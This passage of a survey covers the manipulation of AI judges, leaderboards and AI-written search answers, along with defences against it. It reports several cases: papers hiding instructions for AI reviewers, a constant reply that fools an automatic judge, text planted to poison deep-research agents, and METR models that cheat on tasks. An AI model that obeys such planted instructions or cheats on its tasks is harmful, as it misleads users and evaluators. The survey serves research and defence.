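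*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) instead trained reward models against attacks. Language models trained with these reward models moved less from their starting point, and another language model preferred their answers. The reward model attacked most heavily in training did worse than an ordinary one on a standard test set but produced a better language model. Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well a reward model resisted manipulation, as it had been for Lowd and Meek's spam filters.

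### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena, lets visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The operator turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. A high rank attracts customers and investors, which gives people a reason to cheat.

A small number of votes can matter when two models are close. Suppose a model has lost to its rival in 5,200 of 10,000 votes. Another 400 votes in its favour, less than 4% of the new total, would make them equal. But if the site pairs 100 models at random, these two meet on average once in every 4,950 contests, so an attacker would need about two million contests to cast those 400 votes.

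Because the scoring formula links all the models' scores, a manipulator can help one model by voting against its rivals, even in comparisons that don't include it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min and others, 2025) tested this method in simulations on past votes and found that hundreds of false votes could raise a model's rank.

The attacker must also know which model wrote each anonymous answer. Huang and others, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), could identify the model more than 95% of the time. They estimated, again in a simulation, that about a thousand votes would change the ranking. They worked with the site's operators on countermeasures such as logins, voting limits and checks for bots. These make each false vote more expensive, but they depend on stopping one person from posing as many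 voters.

In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) modelled an attacker who can add false comparisons as real ones arrive, but can't alter earlier comparisons or foresee later ones. They found that the attacker can still have the advantage in the resulting game. They also note that checking where a comparison came from takes far more resources than inventing one.

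A company can gain an advantage without false votes by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best. This is another case of best-of-n sampling, with the leaderboard as the proxy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and others, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

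LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. It replied that every company was welcome to submit more models for testing, so a company that chose to submit fewer was not treated unfairly. This answers the complaint about unequal access but not the statistical one, because if every company tested 27 versions, all their scores would be inflated. The operator can remove this inflation by discarding the private votes and scoring the released model only on new ones. Any real improvement from testing would remain.

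### Automatic judges and reviewers

Some leaderboards replace voters with a language model as judge, which is faster and cheaper. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng and others submitted a "model" that gave the same reply to every question. The reply answered nothing and was written to make the judge confuse the answer with its own instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular test of this kind, it got a win rate of 86.5% against answers from a version of GPT-4. An operator could catch this version by reading a few samples, but the same trick would be harder to find if it were hidden inside plausible answers.

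In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions, often in white text or tiny type, that told any AI reviewer to give a positive review. White text on a white background is also one of the oldest tricks in web spam. That month the organisers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, declared that hiding such instructions to get a favourable review was scientific misconduct.

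In 2026 ICML's organisers used hidden instructions themselves, putting them in submitted papers to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but pasted the papers into one anyway. They rejected papers that those reviewers had submitted. This method works only while reviewers don't look for the hidden text, so it is unlikely to be a lasting defence.

### How to score a model that cheats

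METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't regard the figures as robust.

How cheating is scored can greatly change a model's time horizon, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves 45 properly, cheats on 15 and fails the other 40. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 45% and its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is above 16 hours, perhaps far above if the model also cheats on longer tasks. Leaving out the 15 cheating attempts gives a rate of 53%.

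None of these counts is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. To choose between them, METR would need to know what the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat, and the most direct way to find out is to fix the tasks and run them again.

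## AI-written search answers and the effort to be named in them, 2023 to today

Search engines increasingly show an answer written by a language model above their list of links, or instead of it. Google does this with AI Overviews, as does the search service Perplexity. Such an answer names a few products or companies and cites a few pages. A business that used to aim for the first page of results now wants to be named in the answer.

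### How a page gets into an answer

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI-written search answers are usually produced. A search engine retrieves candidate pages, a second ranking program called a reranker picks a few of them, and a language model reads those and writes an answer that cites some of them. Deep-research agents run many searches for a single question and combine the results into a long report.

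Publishers can influence every step in producing an AI-written answer. They can get a page retrieved through ordinary search optimisation, or add text to someone else's page that the search engine already retrieves. They can reword a page so that the reranker scores it as a closer match to the question. To influence what the model writes, they can argue for their own product or hide instructions to the model in the page. Hidden instructions can work because current models don't perfectly distinguish instructions from data, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Publishers can also add material that models tend to cite, such as statistics, though a model may cite a page without recommending its owner.

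Defences against older spam still help with retrieval. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen and others, which found that the search systems behind AI answers removed traditional web spam, but text aimed at the model that writes the answer still worked. This is unsurprising, since retrieval benefits from more than twenty years of work on web spam and the writing step is new. AI search may therefore limit traditional spam, but manipulators can switch to targeting the model.

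### Clearer writing and manipulation

In 2023 Pranjal Aggarwal and others introduced the term *generative engine optimisation* for changes that make a page more prominent in AI answers. They raised a page's visibility by up to about 40% by adding citations, quotations or statistics, according to *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

Some of these changes help readers. Adding a real statistic is improvement, while adding an invented one is manipulation.

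Researchers disagree about where optimisation becomes manipulation. Li and colleagues write that the two differ in intent, not mechanism, so a page can count as an attack in their tests even though its facts match the original's. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, class ten styles of rewriting as "white-hat", the search industry's term for legitimate methods. Some of these styles add quotations, citations or statistics. Yu and colleagues count such additions as manipulation because the language model that rewrites the page can invent them, but they accept changes of style, such as simpler wording.

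An operator can't observe intent, so it has to judge the text. Clear writing barely improved a text's position in the rankers that Nimase and colleagues tested. Smoother sentences, simpler language and technical terms each gained at most 0.02 on a scale where 1 means moving from last place to first. Adding quotations gained 0.105, and adding statistics gained 0.090.

These gains seem to come from how language models rank items. Nimase and colleagues also tested a different type of ranking model, which scores each item against the query separately. With that model, adding quotations lowered an item's rank, and adding statistics lowered it slightly. Nobody asked readers which version was more useful, so the experiment can't show whether AI rankings track quality.

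### Planted comments in research reports

Early in 2026 a BBC journalist got Google's AI to rank him as the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism. Webmasto's *Google arama sonuçlarında yapay zeka temizliğine başladı* cites this as an example of what hidden instructions and biased lists can do. Probably almost no one else had written about the subject, so the case doesn't show that the same tricks would work for a search where many pages compete.

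In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested more competitive subjects, putting 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software and local restaurants, to three openly available agents. Research agents run many searches but often return to the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on one topic.

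The team's software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the summary of one frequently retrieved page. The team didn't post anything online. The attack had no effect if the search didn't return that page.

The agents received the altered summary in 57% to 76% of runs. When they did, 38% to 51% of their reports named the invented product. For the agent Co-STORM, the two rates were 60.6% and 50.6%, so the attack succeeded in 30.7% of all runs. The attacker didn't need to know what the user would ask or what the agent would search for.

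Longer context gave little protection. Agents still named the product in 30% to 53% of their reports when they read whole Reddit threads, where the planted text made up at most 4% of the thread. The subject mattered more than the length of the context. Agents that had received the text named an invented roadside-assistance service in at least two thirds of their reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown currencies.

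GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, wrote these reports, and newer models may be more careful. The simulation also had no moderators, who might delete a real comment before an agent read it. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues always put the planted text at the end of the page, where an agent is least likely to use it.

After an early version of the study attracted publicity, several online communities reported that people were planting text to influence AI answers, and a forum on medical supplements changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then asked an AI agent 460 questions about risky supplements. Altering a single page made the agent recommend an invented compound 10% of the time.

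They tried three kinds of defence:

- Blocking every page with user-written content stopped the attack but made the reports worse. On these topics it would remove about a fifth of what the agents retrieved, including advice from people who had used the product.
- Simple filters on the incoming pages didn't reliably find the planted text. A short comment recommending a product looks much like other comments.
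- Simple filters on the finished reports didn't reliably find the affected ones either.

Commercial agents differ in how exposed they are to the attack. Pages with user-written content supplied 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but 3 of 748 (0.4%) in reports from OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent may already avoid such pages, though its citations don't list every page it read. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the attack on either product without planting text on the live web.

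### Detectable but hard to filter

Nimase and colleagues compared 15 methods of manipulation under the same conditions. They used 729 items from five collections, mostly products, in lists of seven to ten. A language model ranked each list before and after a change to one item's description, and the gain was

(rank before − rank after)/(number of items − 1)

In a list of ten, a gain of 0.18 is about 1.6 places.

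In the strongest method, TAP, a language model proposes additions to the description, the attacker checks where the ranker places each version, and the next proposals build on the best ones. TAP needed an average of 74 test rankings per item. A model that wrote a single addition without feedback gained 0.053, less than a third as much as TAP.

Attackers who had the ranking model's internal weights but didn't know the operator's instructions to it gained at most 0.031. Feedback therefore helped attackers more than inside knowledge did, as it had helped email senders who could run test messages through a filter. The operator of a public search engine can't easily hide its answers from attackers, even if it keeps its instructions secret.

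Nimase and colleagues then tested whether a platform could filter out the altered descriptions. They asked another language model to judge whether each description was written to influence a ranking instead of to inform a buyer, and set its threshold so that it flagged 6% of unaltered descriptions. A second filter looked for promotional words. When either filter flagged a description, the platform restored the original text.

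| Method | Gain without filters | Share the judge flags | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank, which uses the ranker's weights | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| TAP, Llama writing | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen writing | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Adding quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| A more authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |
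| Several styles combined | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |

The judge scored a random text from TAP with Llama as more suspicious than a random original 95% of the time. But the scores overlap, so a platform that limits false positives to 6% has to let 40% of those texts through. For the combined rewrite and the authoritative tone, over 90% of the versions that reached first place passed the judge, and the versions it caught were mostly ones that had not reached first place.

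Using both filters removes much more of the gain but also flags 10% of unaltered descriptions. These results probably overstate how well the operator's defences work, because Nimase and colleagues didn't let any attacker practise against the judge.

The size of a gain also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The same StealthRank texts gained 0.25 on average under the method's own test script and 0.05 under the shared conditions. Yu and colleagues tried several of the rewriting styles on Amazon listings and found almost no effect on rank. Between 7% and 9% of rewritten listings reached the top three, compared with 7.1% of the originals. Their ranker was GPT-4o-mini, the hardest of the four language models to influence in the larger comparison.

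### Looking for persuasion

Yu and colleagues studied attacks that work by arguing. For example, a product listing might tell a story about trying several products, criticise rivals by name and finish with a verdict. Their system, SCI-Defense, has a language model score each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, unfavourable comparisons with rivals, and a narrative that leads to a choice. In practice, a score of 0.8 on any one device is enough to flag the listing. The platform then moves it to the bottom and can tell the seller which device caused the flag.

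The test used 1,152 attacks that a program had repeatedly revised against the ranker. They raised the share of targeted items in the top three from 16.5% to 57%. SCI-Defense caught 90% of the attacks written as reasoning and 96% of those written as customer reviews, and flagged 1.2% of honest listings. It reduced the share in the top three to 6.7%, below the 16.5% the same items had without an attack. A seller who gets caught is therefore worse off than if they had not tried, as with Google's warnings about fake reviews.

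A false positive rate of 1.2% can still be a problem when manipulation is rare. In a catalogue of a million listings, 10,000 of them manipulated, SCI-Defense would correctly flag about 9,300 and wrongly flag about 11,900, so more than half of the sellers at the bottom of the results would be honest.

SCI-Defense was less effective on web pages, where it caught 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the reviews. It also missed attacks that contained no argument, such as listings that named every conceivable user and purpose. These listings rose in the rankings in 17.5% of cases, and SCI-Defense caught 1 in 120.

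Testing a defence only against attacks that haven't been adapted to it can be misleading. The original attacks were so long that flagging any text over 3,437 characters caught 87% of the reasoning attacks and 80% of the review attacks, with about as few false positives as SCI-Defense. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest listings, the length check did no better than chance. The shorter attacks reached the top three in under 20% of cases, down from 51%, but SCI-Defense at its normal threshold hardly reduced their success.

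The same small model wrote the attacks, ranked the items and served as judge, which may have made detection easier. The paper lists TopCited.ai, which already uses the system, among its authors' affiliations.

### Training a reranker to prefer the original

Li and colleagues designed GEO Defender to counter rewriting that leaves a page's facts unchanged, which fact-checking can't catch. The system has two parts. The first is a reranker trained on triples of an original page, its rewritten version and another relevant page, and it learns to rank the rewritten version below the other two. The second is a set of notes for the model that writes the answer. Another language model compiles these notes by comparing answers in which the defence worked with answers in which it failed.

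Each test search had ten pages, one of them rewritten, and the reranker passed five to the writing model. Without a defence, 50% of answers across five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, used the rewritten page. GEO Defender reduced this to 6%, while a general warning about manipulated sources reduced it only to 47%. GEO Defender learned from 36 examples of three rewriting methods, and it also worked on four methods that weren't in those examples.

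Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately on GPT-5.5. The last column compares the use of honest pages with their use in a search with no rewritten page.

| Defence | Answers that use the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 90% |
| Reranker only | 10% | 99% |
| Notes only | 10% | 78% |
| Both | 5% | 87% |

The reranker alone seems the better choice for most purposes. Adding the notes halves the remaining attacks, but the answers then draw on less of the honest evidence.

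The 50% figure probably overstates what rewriting achieves. It includes answers that would have used the original page anyway, and a page picked at random would reach the writing model half the time. A fall to 6% therefore suggests that the defence ranks a rewritten page well below where its original would have been. That would discourage manipulation, but it would also harshly penalise someone who used the same tools to tidy up a good page. The test counts every rewritten page as an attack, so it can't measure how many honest publishers would be penalised.

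Neither GEO Defender nor SCI-Defense has faced an attacker who optimised fully against it. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that many defences for the Gemini models did well on a fixed set of attacks but failed against slightly altered versions. Their attacks used planted instructions to steal private data, so the results don't give a failure rate for rankings. But the pattern matches audits of image classifiers, in which adaptive attacks beat most published defences.

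Shi and colleagues also found that more capable models were sometimes easier to attack because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Training Gemini on attacks made it harder to manipulate without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. The researchers don't consider this training sufficient by itself and recommend defences at several levels.

### Google's rule and the companies that rank themselves first

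Google extended a spam rule to AI answers in May 2026. Pages that break it can lose rank or disappear from the index, according to Webmasto. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam updates also covered AI answers by June.

These penalties suit a publisher who manipulates answers from his own site, but are poorly suited to a comment planted on Reddit or Wikipedia. Removing the page from the index would also remove everyone else's contributions, and the attacker would lose only a throwaway account.

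Companies commonly publish self-ranking lists on their own sites, such as an article on the best marketing agencies that puts the agency publishing it first. Search Engine Journal describes these lists as effective in ordinary search and therefore also in AI answers that draw on search results. In January 2026 the search consultant Lily Ray noticed sharp falls in visibility at several large brands that used them, which she described in *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* By March she had found about 30 such sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Hitting Self-Promotional Listicles Hard Again?* (2026). This is weak evidence that the lists caused the falls, because she started from sites that had dropped and looked for what they had in common, so she could have missed sites that used the same lists and kept their rank.

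In October, Ray published a more systematic measurement based on 100 searches for business software. Of the Google AI answers that cited a company's self-ranking list, 83% did not recommend that company, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. The article also reports a 38% fall in how often AI Overviews cite such lists.

The 83% is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the same companies would have appeared without their lists. If the answer would have recommended them 5% of the time anyway, a rate of 17% would mean the lists still worked. Rijo also points out that Ray has a commercial interest, because consultancies like hers sell audits and recovery work to companies Google has penalised.

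An AI search system can also discount a company's praise of itself and still take the other names from that company's list. This gives companies a reason to list each other, and Search Engine Journal reports that they increasingly agree to do so. Two link farms gained from the same kind of exchange under PageRank. Publishers changed tactics and Google rewrote its rules within the same year, so the contest hasn't settled.

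### When a better defence makes restraint harder

Most of these defences are meant to make attacks fail more often. Hu (2025) shows in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* that this can backfire if publishers had been holding back from attacking.

In his model, two publishers compete for the same customers and decide in each round whether to attack the AI ranking. If neither attacks, each gets half the market. An attack costs c, as a share of the market, and succeeds with probability p. If only one publisher's attack succeeds, that publisher takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its original size, because the answers are worse and users trust them less. Each publisher holds back until the other attacks, and after that both attack in every round.

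Holding back is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

where δ is the value a publisher puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's.

Suppose that c is 0.02, β is 0.2 and δ is 0.6. A publisher who attacks first gains p/2 − c in that round. In every later round he loses (1 − β)p²/2 + c compared with continued restraint. He values each round at 60% of the one before, so all his later losses together are worth 1.5 times the loss in a single round (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1.5).

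| Chance that an attack succeeds | Gain in the first round | Loss in each later round | Value of all later losses | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.430 | 0.344 | 0.516 | No |
| 40% | 0.180 | 0.084 | 0.126 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.036 | No |

When attacks succeed 90% of the time, the publishers hold back because attacking each other would ruin the market for both. A defence that lowers the success rate to 40% makes mutual attacks much less damaging, so attacking becomes worthwhile. The publishers hold back again only if the defence is far stronger, as in the last row.

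A defence may also have no effect on what publishers decide. If they can choose how strong an attack to make, the most profitable attack in this example succeeds about 42% of the time, so limiting the success rate to 70% or 50% does not change their choice.

Cheap attacks make restraint even harder. Hu suggests estimating c by dividing the cost of an attack by the profit at stake, so a $50 attack on searches worth $10,000 per round has a c of 0.005. At a 10% success rate, attacking gains 0.045 in the first round, and the later losses are worth only 0.0135. In this model, a higher c always makes restraint easier to sustain, so a defence that raises the attacker's cost, for example by penalising failed attempts, avoids the paradox.

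Restraint is probably much harder to sustain in a real market. Hu's basic model has only two identical publishers, and each can see whether the other has attacked. A software company with fifty competitors can rarely tell whether a rival's place in an AI answer came from manipulation, as Hu acknowledges.

The paradox also matters only where publishers are holding back from attacks, and the spread of self-ranking lists suggests that many aren't. If both publishers attack in every round, lowering the success rate of each attack from 90% to 40% reduces the chance that at least one succeeds from 99% to 64%, and lowering it to 10% reduces that chance to 19%.
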